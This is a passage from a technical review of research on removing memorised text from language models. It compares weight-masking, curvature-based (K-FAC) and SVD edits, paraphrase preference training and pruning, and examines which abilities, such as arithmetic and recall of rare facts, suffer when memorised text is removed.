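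The averaging argument also counts against a single strong direction common to all recital, because such a direction would not be among the flattest. Suppose 1% of the 10,000 texts were memorised, and each had a curvature of 50 along the same direction. The average would be 0.5, which is 100 times that of a direction used by one memorised text and half that of the direction shared by all texts. The common direction could stay near the bottom only if recital were much rarer in the sample or each passage depended on it weakly, perhaps because the model was very confident.

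## Does removing one set of memorised texts also remove unrelated ones?

Removing one set of memorised texts sometimes removes unrelated ones too, depending on the method. A model trained to suppress memorised web pages can still recite most famous quotations. Deleting the parts of the model that ordinary text uses least stops it from reciting most of the web pages and most of the quotations, even though this method doesn't use a list of passages to forget. This may be because memorised texts have something in common inside the model, or because exact recital is so fragile that almost any damage disrupts it.

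Merullo and colleagues made the most direct comparison. They applied three edits (BalancedSubnet, the K-FAC edit and the SVD edit) to OLMo-2 models, then tested whether the models still recited training passages, mostly from web pages, and historical quotations. Only BalancedSubnet needs a forget set.

### How BalancedSubnet chooses weights

In *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models*, Sakarvadia, Ajith and colleagues (2024) compared 17 ways of reducing memorisation and recommended BalancedSubnet, one of five they had designed. The method learns which few weights to set to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

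Each weight has a switch, and the switches together form a mask $m$. The method runs the masked model on the forget set and on ordinary text that the model has not memorised, and measures the loss on each. In outline, it then adjusts the mask to lower

$$L_{\text{ordinary}}(m) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forget}}(m),$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much forgetting counts relative to preserving ordinary text. A switch is either on or off, so it has no slope for gradient descent to follow. BalancedSubnet gets round this with a straight-through estimator. It keeps an adjustable number behind each switch, uses only the on-or-off version when it runs the model, and updates the number as if the switch were a smooth dial. At the end of training, it permanently zeroes the weights whose switches are off.

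Sakarvadia and colleagues also tested Subnet, a version of BalancedSubnet without the ordinary-text term. It finds weights the model needs to reproduce memorised passages, whether or not the model also needs them for other text. They compared the two methods on Pythia 6.9B, using passages that Chang and colleagues collected. The unedited model reproduced 89.3% of them. Subnet cut this to 3.2% but raised perplexity from 19.5 to 29.4, while BalancedSubnet cut it to 6.5% and raised perplexity only to 22.7. Hard Concrete, the best of the neuron-finding methods in Chang and colleagues' tests, did worse than BalancedSubnet on both measures, cutting reproduction to 13.7% and raising perplexity to 27.0.

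BalancedSubnet's training objective does not include memorised text outside the forget set, so any change in the model's recall of such text, a psalm for example, is a side effect. This makes the method useful for measuring whether removing one set of memorised texts also removes others. Merullo and colleagues applied it only to MLP weights, with a sparsity ratio of 0.15% and five passes over the training passages.

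### Two edits without a forget set

The K-FAC edit starts from the decomposition described earlier, which writes a weight matrix as a sum of components $C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$, each with an estimated curvature of $\lambda_i\mu_j$. It ranks the components from highest to lowest curvature and keeps them in that order until they hold a chosen fraction $\rho$ of the total. It then sets the other coefficients to zero and rebuilds the matrix from the set $S$ that remains:

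$$W_{\text{edited}} = \sum_{(i,j)\in S} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \sum_{(i,j)\in S}\lambda_i\mu_j \ \ge\ \rho\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j.$$

Keeping 60% of the curvature can mean deleting far more than 40% of the components. The four components in the earlier example had curvatures of 50, 2, 0.5 and 0.02. The top one holds 95% of the total, so an edit with $\rho = 0.6$ would keep it and delete the other three.

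For the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2, Merullo and colleagues got the best results by keeping 60% of the curvature in the gate and up projections of layers 23, 24 and 25, out of 32 layers. They tried thresholds from 60% to 90%, so this one removed the most curvature.

The SVD edit deletes the weakest components of a weight matrix's singular value decomposition, which can be computed without any text. The best version changed only layer 21, with pruning ratios of 50% for the gate projection and 0.5% for the up and down projections. Merullo and colleagues suggest, but did not directly test, that the edit works because a trained matrix may amplify common input patterns most, so its weakest components would be ones rarely used for ordinary text.

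Although neither edit has a forget set, the researchers used memorised text to choose the settings. They tested which layers and thresholds made the model recite fewer known passages while preserving the rest of the model. Goodfire acknowledges this in its summary and suggests that future versions could choose the settings from dataset statistics alone. For now, the edits are tuned to one collection of memorised text, and only the historical quotations were not used in designing them.

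### Web passages and quotations in OLMo-2

The training passages came from Dolma, a public corpus, and had 48-token suffixes, compared with 8 tokens for the quotations. The table gives strict accuracy before and after each edit.

| Model | Edit | Dolma passages | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
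| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 1B | None | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |

Each of the three edits nearly eliminated recitation of the Dolma passages, but BalancedSubnet left well over half of the quotations intact. The edits rank in the same order on the looser score, which allows small errors. On that score, the 7B model still produced 79.0% of the quotations after BalancedSubnet, 30.4% after SVD and 23.8% after K-FAC.

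In one sample, given the line "Double, double toil and trouble" from *Macbeth*, the 7B model edited with BalancedSubnet continued correctly with "Fire burn, and cauldron bubble", but the version edited with K-FAC only repeated "toil and trouble".

In the 7B model, the K-FAC and SVD edits suppressed more quotations than BalancedSubnet did and raised perplexity less. In the 1B model they raised perplexity more than BalancedSubnet did, so some of their wider effect there may come from greater overall damage to the model. The abstract's claim that the K-FAC edit maintains lower perplexity than BalancedSubnet holds only for the 7B model.

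The SVD edit also complicates the curvature account, because in the 7B model it did almost as well as the K-FAC edit without using curvature information, and it changed a different layer. The K-FAC edit had a clear advantage only in the 1B model. So suppressing quotations does not require finding the exact low-curvature components, although weak singular components may overlap with them.

### Did BalancedSubnet train on the passages that tested it?

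The two accounts of this experiment differ on whether the methods were tested on the same Dolma passages used to train and tune them. According to an appendix of the paper, Merullo and colleagues used half of 1,000 passages to train BalancedSubnet and choose the K-FAC settings, and the other half to test both methods. Goodfire's summary describes the tested passages as "memorized sequences that both methods had been trained on".

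The meaning of BalancedSubnet's 6.0% depends on which description is right. If Goodfire's is right, the figure only shows that the method can remove its own forget set. If the appendix is right, learning to suppress 500 passages also suppressed nearly all of 500 others, which would be strong transfer within one kind of text. Duplicates alone would not explain it, because the researchers had removed passages with nearly identical suffixes.

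At least some of the figures seem to cover passages from both halves. The unedited 7B model scored 99.9% on Dolma, which is possible with 1,000 passages but not with 500. For the 1B model, the appendix describes a test set of 125 passages out of 650, but the unedited model's exact score of 98.46% matches 640 out of 650, and the K-FAC edit's 2.8% is possible with 650 passages but not with 125. BalancedSubnet's scores are all whole percentages, so we can't tell from them which set was used.

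The sample outputs suggest that BalancedSubnet affected some kinds of text more than others. Given ten randomly chosen memorised prefixes, the edited 7B model ended up repeating the word "measure" on seven, including a table of Spanish verbs, an advertising notice and a poem by Emily Dickinson. It continued the other three, two gospel verses and a list of numbers, just as the unedited model did.

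This behaviour also suggests how removing some web passages could remove others without the passages sharing storage. BalancedSubnet's objective rewards a high loss on the forget set, and confident nonsense produces a very high loss. The mask may therefore have made some common feature of web templates trigger nonsense. Any other template with that feature would then trigger it too, wherever the model stores that template's wording.

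### Eight tokens or forty-eight

The gap between 6.0% and 60.0% could be due to length rather than a failure to transfer, because the model had to recite only 8 tokens of a quotation correctly, but 48 of a Dolma passage. A rough calculation, which Merullo and colleagues don't make, shows how much length could matter. Suppose that after an edit, each token in any passage has the same probability $q$ of being correct if the recital has been correct up to that point. The model then recites a Dolma passage correctly with probability $q^{48}$ and a quotation with probability $q^8$, so the expected accuracy on quotations is the sixth root of the accuracy on Dolma.

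| Model | Edit | Dolma, observed | Quotations, predicted | Quotations, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 63% | 60.0% |
| 7B | K-FAC | 3.4% | 57% | 16.1% |
| 7B | SVD | 3.0% | 56% | 17.5% |
| 1B | BalancedSubnet | 3.0% | 56% | 57.0% |
| 1B | K-FAC | 2.8% | 55% | 27.7% |
| 1B | SVD | 3.2% | 56% | 39.6% |

If the figures are taken at face value, BalancedSubnet damaged quotations as much per token as Dolma passages, and quotations looked safe only because their suffixes were shorter. On the same reading, the K-FAC and SVD edits damaged quotations much more than Dolma passages.

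However, the assumption of a constant chance of error fails for BalancedSubnet, because the edited 7B model usually went wrong much sooner than the calculation assumes. On Dolma suffixes, its published average edit distance (the number of token changes needed to turn the output into the true suffix) was 86% of the suffix's length, so only about 14% matched. With a constant chance of error, the model would get about 16 tokens into a suffix, on average, before its first mistake, and its output would match at least a third of the suffix.

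The same scores limit how many Dolma passages could have survived for eight tokens. An output with its first 8 tokens correct can be wrong in at most 40 of 48 places, a distance of 83%. After BalancedSubnet, 6% of the 7B model's outputs were perfect and another 5% had a distance of at most a quarter of the suffix's length. Since the average distance was 86%, at most about 26% of outputs could have started with eight correct tokens without being in either of those groups. Adding the three percentages gives a ceiling of about 37% for the 7B model, and the same reasoning gives 38% for the 1B model.

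At equal lengths, at most 37% of Dolma passages survived BalancedSubnet, compared with 60% of quotations. The edit therefore removed a smaller share of quotations, though the difference is less than the original figures suggest. One section of the paper swaps the prefix and suffix lengths. If that version is correct, the Dolma suffixes were 64 tokens long and the upper bound is 45%, still below 60%.

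This comparison is harder to make for the K-FAC edit. Its average distance on Dolma was 70%, close to the 72% that a constant error rate would give if nothing matched after the first mistake. But the edited model writes fluent text, which will share some words and punctuation with the true suffix by chance. Its first mistake may therefore come earlier than the distance suggests, and its true eight-token accuracy on Dolma could be well below the predicted 57%. The published scores can't show whether the edit reduced recitation of quotations more than recitation of Dolma passages, or about equally. Scoring only the first eight tokens of each Dolma suffix would settle this without any new edits.

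The K-FAC and SVD edits removed most of the quotations, so quotations are not simply harder to erase. The difference between the edits must come from what each one changes. BalancedSubnet selects weights that matter to a particular set of passages, while the other two remove large parts of a matrix without regard to any passage.

### Training a model to prefer paraphrases

*ParaPO* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the effect of its training method transfers from memorised web text to books. The method, Paraphrase Preference Optimization, trains a model to prefer a paraphrase of a memorised passage to the original, and does not try to delete the passage.

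The researchers gave each model the openings of a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced most closely. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, paraphrased them. For each original $x$ and paraphrase $y$, they then trained the first model to reduce

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}\right),$$

where $\pi$ is the model's current probability for a text, $\pi_0$ is its probability before training, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scaling factor. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more likely relative to the original.

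They tested the model on three kinds of copying. For web pages and books, they gave it an opening and counted the continuations that overlapped with the original by more than half. For stories, poems and speeches that it wrote on request, they measured the percentage of 11-grams (runs of 11 words) that also occur in the Pile. They also checked whether it could still recite the opening of a public-domain book or poem when asked by title. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in per cent:

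| Training | Web pages | Books | Creative writing | Quotation on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Unlearning books, gradient ascent | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |
| Unlearning books, NPO | 28.3 | 0.0 | 17.7 | 17.0 |
| ParaPO on random web text | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO on memorised web text | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation (NPO), an unlearning method designed to be more stable, both used the book passages in the test as their forget set. They almost eliminated recital of those passages, but had much less effect on web pages and almost none on creative writing. ParaPO cut recital of books by 90% without training on any book passages from the test.

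The comparison is slightly uneven because unlearning used books while ParaPO used web pages, and transfer may be easier in one direction than the other. Unlearning books also reduced quotation on request by about a third, so its effect extended beyond the forget set to similar material. It barely affected quotation in a second model, Qwen2.5 7B, but that model initially recited only 1.8% of the book passages, so there was little to unlearn.

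The run on random web text serves as a control because it used the same procedure and the same kind of source, but with passages the model had not necessarily memorised. It produced about three-quarters of ParaPO's effect on web pages but only about a fifth of its effect on books, so most of the effect on books depended on training with memorised passages. The researchers suggest that a model can't learn a consistent preference from a pair of texts unless it has memorised one of them.

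The drop in book recital is less striking because ordinary instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, also reduced it, from 16.0% to 1.8%, without targeting memorised text. (The baseline differs slightly between the paper's tables.) The tuned model was slightly better at quotation on request, at 30.0% compared with 26.5%, so it had not lost its memorised texts in general. It may still have the books memorised but be less likely to continue a passage from them.

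ParaPO also seems to have more effect on when the model recites text than on what text it stores. One version of the training started from Tulu 3, an instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. It mixed in general preference data and added a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that either allowed or forbade copying. With copying forbidden, the trained model reproduced 7.6% of web passages and 10.5% of requested quotations. With copying allowed, the same weights reproduced 16.1% and 27.5%, compared with 19.9% and 28.0% before training.

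The transfer is therefore better evidence for a common signal or process than for common storage. The signal could simply be high confidence. On web documents held out of training, ParaPO reduced a text's probability most when the original model had predicted it very well. The model may have learned to avoid continuations it is unusually confident in, which would affect memorised web pages and books alike.

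Unless a system prompt allows copying, the method also removes recitation that users might want. Quotation on request fell to 1.5%, and scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning fell by about 3 to 5 points.

### Could general damage explain the transfer?

As explained earlier, slight damage throughout a model can break long recitals but leave ordinary text readable.

The K-FAC edit raised the 7B model's perplexity by 20%, which means the geometric mean probability of the correct next token fell by about 17%. BalancedSubnet raised perplexity by 24% but left most quotations intact. This seems to be evidence against general damage as the cause of the lost quotations, because BalancedSubnet harmed ordinary text more but had less effect on quotations.

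But the same average can result from different kinds of damage. BalancedSubnet's 24% corresponds to an increase of 0.21 in the average loss per token. If the model produced confident nonsense in some texts, raising the loss there by 10 per token, only 2% of tokens would have to be affected to explain the whole increase. Everything else, including most quotations, could be almost untouched. The sample outputs show this kind of nonsense on some ordinary prompts. For example, the model completes "The opposite of up is" with "down", then repeats "measure".

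Merullo and colleagues also report how closely each edited model's ten most likely next tokens match the original's, with a maximum score of 1. BalancedSubnet scored 0.97, while K-FAC and SVD scored 0.91. By this measure, K-FAC and SVD, the edits that suppressed quotations, changed the model's ordinary predictions more than BalancedSubnet did, even though the edits were matched on perplexity.

### Pruning without looking for memorised text

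*Pruning as a Defense* (Gupta, Waghela and colleagues, 2025) reports that simple pruning is enough to reduce memorisation. *Controllable Memorization in LLMs via Weight Pruning* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways of removing 30% of the weights in a model's attention and MLP matrices.

Like BalancedSubnet, their method learns a mask over individual weights. They trained one version only to predict 45,000 ordinary web sentences well. Two others also used 14,000 passages from a public benchmark for extracting memorised text, one to keep the model reciting them and the other to stop it. For the version meant to stop recital, they alternated between improving predictions on ordinary text and pushing the loss on the benchmark passages towards a chosen threshold. They set a threshold because raising that loss without limit damaged the model.

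They tested recital on another 1,000 passages from the same benchmark. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, served as a comparison, together with SparseGPT and Wanda, two standard methods that also take the model's activations into account. These are the results for Pythia 2.8B:

| Pruning method | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Passages recited exactly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 49.4% |
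| Wanda | 21.4 | 21.5% |
| SparseGPT | 21.7 | 16.2% |
| Magnitude | 27.0 | 2.6% |
| Learned mask, ordinary text only | 23.1 | 0.3% |
| Learned mask, preserving recital | 21.7 | 51.0% |
| Learned mask, suppressing recital | 23.1 | 0.0% |

Wanda removed more than half of the recitals while raising perplexity by only about 6%. The mask trained only on ordinary text removed nearly all of them and raised perplexity by 15%, with no information about what the model had memorised. Both increases were smaller than the one the K-FAC edit caused in the 7B OLMo-2, so that edit's effect on recital is not remarkable in itself.

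Suppression on new passages is evidence of transfer only if it exceeds the suppression from a mask that never used the memorised passages. The suppressing mask reduced exact recital of the 1,000 test passages to zero, but the mask that never used the 14,000 memorised passages reduced it to 0.3%, so those passages contributed almost nothing to the result.

Still, how much recital survives depends on which weights are removed, not only on how much the removal damages ordinary text. Magnitude pruning raised perplexity far more than the ordinary-text mask did but preserved more recitals. SparseGPT and the preserving mask had similar perplexities, yet one model recited 16.2% of the passages and the other 51.0%. A mask that keeps only the weights needed for ordinary text apparently removes many of those needed for recital, as one would expect from the averaging argument for the K-FAC edit.

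Ni and colleagues instead suggest that their ordinary-text mask reduces memorisation because it makes the model better at generalising. That could fit their GPT-Neo models, whose perplexity on Wikipedia text fell after pruning, but not the Pythia models, whose perplexity rose.

The preserving mask provides the better evidence of transfer. In GPT-Neo 1.3B, it raised exact recital of the test passages from 45.1% to 60.3%, even though it removed 30% of the weights. A variant that removed only 0.3% raised it to 65.5%. General damage can't explain an increase. Choosing weights to improve recital of one set of passages improved recital of another, so the two sets must have something in common. But both sets came from the same benchmark and may include similar templates, so the result doesn't show whether transfer occurs between texts as different as a licence and a psalm.

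### A model that improves after the edit

General damage is a much less likely explanation in image classifiers. Merullo and colleagues edited a vision transformer, one of the classifiers they had trained with 10% random labels. Its training data was ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. They applied the K-FAC edit to the first and last MLPs, keeping 75% of the curvature, and compared it with an SVD edit.

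| Edit | Memorised wrong labels | Correct labels for the same images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

The K-FAC edit made the model better at classifying new photographs, whereas general damage would have made it worse. After the edit, the model also gave the correct label for most of the images whose wrong labels it had memorised. The edit must have removed something that supported the wrong labels, and it did this for thousands of unrelated images without a list of them.

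This evidence applies only partly to language. A random label contradicts everything else the model has learned about the image, so once the label is removed, the model can give the correct answer. The model has no better answer to give in place of a memorised psalm, which doesn't contradict anything else it has learned. The classifier also produces a single label, whereas a recital can fail at any of 48 tokens.

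### Controls for a language model

Researchers could test the general-damage explanation by comparing memorised passages with ordinary text that is equally easy to disrupt. They could collect prompts that the unedited model continues with great confidence without having memorised the continuation, such as a prompt containing an invented list that the model has to copy. They would record the unedited model's 48-token continuations, then count how many the edited model reproduces exactly. If the K-FAC edit left only 3% of these intact too, its effect on Dolma passages would not be specific to memorisation. If it left most of them intact, general damage could not explain the loss of recitation.

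The published samples are only weak evidence on this question. The K-FAC edit changed how the 7B model continued "The capital of France is", "The opposite of up is" and "Hello everyone, today I'm going to be", although the model still answered "Paris" and "down". These continuations are much less certain than those of memorised texts, so they would change more easily anyway.

Another control would be to remove randomly chosen components from the same matrices, or add random noise to them, until the model matched the K-FAC-edited model on both perplexity and the ranking of its most likely tokens. If only about 16% of quotations survived this as well, there would be no reason to attribute the loss to the choice of low-curvature components. Merullo and colleagues report neither control.

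BalancedSubnet needs a different control, modelled on ParaPO's run with random text. Researchers would train a mask to suppress 500 web passages that the model predicts well but has not memorised, then test whether the model still recites memorised ones. If recitation fell as much as it does with a memorised forget set, the mask would be suppressing web templates in general. If recitation fell only when the forget set was memorised, the memorised passages would share something beyond their style.

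## Which other abilities depend on the weights that hold memorised text?

Arithmetic and recall of facts, especially rare ones, depend heavily on the weights that hold memorised text. Logical reasoning and answering questions about a supplied text depend on them much less. The main evidence is the K-FAC edit, which deletes low-curvature components from three MLP layers of the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 and stops most recital. But an ability that fails along with recital may just use parts of the model that most text doesn't need, rather than being a form of memorisation.

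### Benchmark scores after the edit

Merullo and colleagues tested the edited model on several kinds of task. The table gives its scores as a share of the unedited model's.

| Kind of task | Example | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | Work out whether "not True and False" is true | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source supplied | Answer a trivia question with the Wikipedia page in the prompt | 93–99% |
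| Questions from memory | Answer the same question without the page | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | Add two 2-digit numbers or solve a school word problem | 66–74% |
| Memorised text | Continue a web template or a famous quotation | 3–16% |

TriviaQA gives the cleanest comparison between remembering and reading, because both versions ask the same kind of trivia question. The score fell from 78.0% to 64.8% when the model answered from memory, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant page.

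Some questions that require outside knowledge were hardly affected. On OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, the score fell from 80.4% to 80.0% when the model was given no supporting fact. The drop may be small because the test is multiple choice, so the model only has to recognise the right answer, whereas TriviaQA requires it to produce a name. It could also be small because the science facts are more widely known than most trivia.

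The edit also left attention heads unchanged, and a model needs those to find an answer in a supplied page or apply a rule from the prompt. Most edits that change only MLPs might therefore preserve these abilities. This can't be the whole explanation, because BalancedSubnet also changed only MLP weights and lowered the score on TriviaQA with the page supplied slightly more, to 70.8%.

Goodfire relates the results to AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's suggestion that models might do better with less memory, keeping only a "cognitive core". Much of the reasoning survived the edit, but the results don't show that it improved. On the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, the average fell from 49.9% to 47.5%. The largest gain, from 76.4% to 81.2% on true-or-false expressions, was 12 questions out of 250 and could easily be due to chance.

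Merullo and colleagues give one of these expressions, "False or not (True) and False", as an example of improved reasoning. The edited model correctly answers False, where the original answers True. But it still groups the terms wrongly and evaluates "False or not (True)" as True. It gets the right answer only because it joins the two parts with "and", where the original used "or".

### Correct reasoning, wrong sums

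GSM8K is a set of school word problems that take several steps to solve. The edit lowered the model's score on it from 67.5% to 44.7%, while BalancedSubnet, which raised perplexity slightly more, lowered it only to 61.0%.

In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model followed the same steps as the original and correctly found 80 sheep for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse, but it then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues say that not all of the edited model's solutions follow the original's so closely, so this example doesn't show that calculation caused most of the failures.

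The other scores support that explanation. On BIG-Bench Hard, multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2% to 11.6% and counting objects in a list from 62.4% to 39.6%. The other 25 tasks fell by only about one point on average. BalancedSubnet barely affected multistep arithmetic but also lowered the counting score, to 45.6%, so counting may be fragile in general.

MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam, shows a similar contrast between subjects. The mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while computer science went from 26.1% to 26.3%, a difference of one question out of 410. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%, and the model lost more than half of its mathematics score above that level. Scores in business, chemistry and physics, which also involve calculation, fell by about 4 to 6 points. History and law scores fell by less than 2 points, although these subjects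 require a lot of factual knowledge.

A modest loss of accuracy on each calculation would be enough to explain the GSM8K result. If a problem needs four calculations and the edited model gets each one right 90% as often as before, it will solve about 66% as many problems, which matches the share of its GSM8K score that it kept. On SimpleMath, a set of two-digit additions and subtractions that Merullo and colleagues generated, the model kept at most 74% of its score, though each problem needs only one calculation. The loss per calculation may be smaller on word problems because many use small or round numbers.

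### Rare facts suffer most

Merullo and colleagues also tested 26 kinds of factual relation, such as which city is a country's capital. Overall accuracy fell from 74.9% to 64.4%. Accuracy on the most common relations, including a country's largest city and a band's lead singer, changed by a few points at most, while accuracy on the least common, such as a company's chief executive, fell by as much as 78% of its original value.

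This fits the averaging argument, since a fact that the model needs for many texts should depend on higher-curvature components, which the edit keeps.

The ranking of relations is only a rough guide to frequency, though. It comes from a study of an earlier OLMo model with different training data, and it orders relations by how readily that model represented them in a simple linear form. Answers for common relations may also be easier to guess. A model that can no longer retrieve a country's largest city can give the best-known one and will often be right, but no similar guess works for an obscure company's chief executive. A fall of 78% could also mean only a few lost answers if the model got few chief executives right to begin with.

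### Predicting the damage from activations

The edit can harm a task only if the task's text activates the deleted components. In the earlier notation, where an MLP matrix receives the input $a$ and the edit keeps the components in $S$, the matrix's output changes by

$$\Delta o = -\sum_{(i,j)\notin S} C_{ij}\,(v_j^\top a)\,u_i.$$

Deleting components can change the output substantially only if $a$ contains a lot of their patterns $v_j$. Even then, performance on the task drops only if later layers depend on the deleted part of the output.

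Merullo and colleagues compared how strongly different texts activated the top tenth and bottom half of the spectrum in the three edited layers. Memorised text activated the bottom half about 1.6 times as strongly as OpenBookQA questions given with their supporting fact. Those questions and true-or-false expressions resembled ordinary text. SimpleMath and TriviaQA were more like memorised text, with relatively more activity in the bottom half. The edit also damaged these two tasks more.

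This is a useful check on the mechanism, but it covers only four tasks, and Merullo and colleagues already knew how the edit had affected performance on them. They don't report a correlation across all the benchmarks. SimpleMath inputs are also unusual text, mostly digits and symbols, so they might activate uncommon patterns even if the model didn't have to calculate anything. Lists of similar numbers with nothing to calculate would make a good control.

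### Is arithmetic memorised?

A model could memorise many sums, because there are only 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and a large training set probably contains many of their sums. Goodfire compares this to people using multiplication tables for mental arithmetic. If the model stores sums as separate facts, it makes sense that an edit aimed at memorised text would remove them.

The model might instead calculate the answers with precise mechanisms that it uses only for arithmetic. Merullo and colleagues cite two 2025 studies of how language models do arithmetic. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that the models use a "bag of heuristics", while Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark describe a more sophisticated mechanism in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*.

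A bag of heuristics is somewhere between memorisation and calculation. A rule for sums in a certain range isn't a stored answer, but it is useful for far fewer texts than a rule of grammar. Goodfire mentions earlier work that found features each involved in adding particular ranges of numbers. A trigonometric mechanism would be much harder to describe as memorisation, but it could still be low in the curvature spectrum if little of the sampled text involved addition. The benchmark results are therefore compatible with both studies.

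The edited model's mistakes could help distinguish these possibilities. If the model had stored sums one by one, it should fail on scattered problems and do better on sums that are common in the training data. If it had used heuristics for number ranges, the mistakes should cluster in some of those ranges. If it had used one mechanism for all addition, damage to that mechanism should affect every range. The single wrong digit in the sheep problem is consistent with all three.

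### Low curvature as a sign of rare use

Both accounts of arithmetic are compatible with a simpler interpretation, that the bottom of the spectrum contains whatever the model seldom uses. On this interpretation, memorised passages, obscure facts and the mechanisms for arithmetic are all there because the model needs them for few texts. Bernstein and colleagues summarise the finding of Merullo and colleagues differently, saying that the top of the spectrum encodes "reasoning-like structure" and the lower part encodes memorised samples. Goodfire's own description of the lower part is broader and includes "other rarely-used patterns". Merullo and colleagues also acknowledge that uncommon directions could correspond to precise and sophisticated structure.

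Rare use of components explains the benchmark results better because it doesn't require the model to have memorised sums. A rare task doesn't necessarily depend on rarely used components. Few web pages contain true-or-false puzzles or rules for an invented language, yet the model can handle both mostly with components it also uses for other tasks, such as those that copy from the prompt or follow a pattern.

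If rarity is what matters, the abilities that suffer should depend on the text used to estimate the curvature. If Merullo and colleagues repeated the calculation with much more arithmetic in the sample, the components needed for sums should move up the curvature spectrum, and the edit should spare arithmetic while still disrupting recitation of memorised text. If arithmetic still failed just as badly, this would suggest that it shares something more specific with memorised text.

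### Writing new facts into flat directions

If most text seldom uses the flat directions, it should be possible to store new information there without disturbing much else. Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026), in *CrispEdit*, used this idea to update facts in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Meta. They estimated curvature from Wikipedia text with K-FAC, then trained five MLP layers on 3,000 new facts. At each training step, they removed the part of the gradient along high-curvature components, so that the update followed only the flatter ones:

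$$Q_{\text{flat}} = \sum_{\lambda_i\mu_j \le \tau} (u_i^\top Q\, v_j)\,u_i v_j^\top.$$

Here $Q$ is the gradient for a weight matrix and $\tau$ is the curvature limit. CrispEdit excluded components that held 70% or 90% of the total curvature, depending on the dataset. It therefore changes the contents of the flat components, whereas the K-FAC edit deletes them.

The table compares CrispEdit with ordinary fine-tuning, which had no such restriction, on three collections of facts. It shows the percentage of new facts each model gave correctly and its scores on GSM8K and MMLU, an easier exam than MMLU-Pro.

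| Facts | Method | New facts correct | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZsRE | None | 2.1 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| ZsRE | Fine-tuning | 46.8 | 69.3 | 50.0 |
| ZsRE | CrispEdit | 80.5 | 69.5 | 76.0 |
| CounterFact | None | 1.2 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| CounterFact | Fine-tuning | 12.3 | 67.4 | 18.0 |
| CounterFact | CrispEdit | 79.4 | 69.3 | 76.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | None | 9.3 | 69.5 | 73.5 |
| WikiBigEdit | Fine-tuning | 23.3 | 69.5 | 59.0 |
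| WikiBigEdit | CrispEdit | 77.0 | 69.3 | 74.0 |

CrispEdit taught the model most of the new facts without lowering either score much. The small gains on GSM8K are probably noise, since each benchmark used only 200 questions. Accuracy on the new facts fell to 57.4% on ZsRE, 38.4% on CounterFact and 28.4% on WikiBigEdit when the researchers asked the questions without a short instruction to answer them.

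MMLU scores hardly changed even after ordinary fine-tuning, so they are weak evidence about whether flat directions are safer. GSM8K is more informative because its score fell, but the model may not have lost its ability to do arithmetic. In sample outputs, the fine-tuned model repeats phrases such as "endangered species" over and over, which would ruin any written solution. CrispEdit may preserve the GSM8K score mainly by protecting the model's ability to write coherent text. Protection based on only 50 samples of text kept the score at 74.0%, although such a small sample is unlikely to include much arithmetic.

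Deleting flat components harms arithmetic, but writing new facts to them doesn't. Deletion removes everything the components hold. Writing a fact about an opera singer adds a change $\Delta W$ that has an effect only when the input activates the same patterns, which an arithmetic problem probably won't do. There are millions of flat components, so the new facts may use almost none of the ones that arithmetic depends on.

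CrispEdit therefore supports the idea that ordinary text seldom uses these directions. It doesn't show whether they mainly hold memorised text, because Ikram and colleagues did not test whether the edited model could still recite such text. Reasoning would also stay intact if the new facts overwrote memorised passages. A useful test would be whether the model recites fewer licences and psalms after 3,000 or 10,000 edits.

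### When flat directions are not harmless

Edits along flat directions can still do harm. Editing datasets also test whether facts similar to the edited ones stay unchanged. On CounterFact, the model's score on this test fell from 89.4% to 55.2%, even though MMLU was steady. Similar facts presumably activate many of the same patterns, so changing one affects the others. In the smaller Qwen-2.5-1.5B, writing the ZsRE facts lowered MMLU from 61.9% to 57.8% and the score on an instruction-following test from 48.3% to 32.8%, while GSM8K stayed at about 58%.

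Ikram and colleagues also varied the curvature limit. When they excluded only half of the total curvature while writing the CounterFact facts into the weights, the GSM8K score fell to 43.5%. Excluding 60% brought it back to 75.0%. The score did not collapse with the other two datasets, so curvature matters, but how much depends on what is being written.

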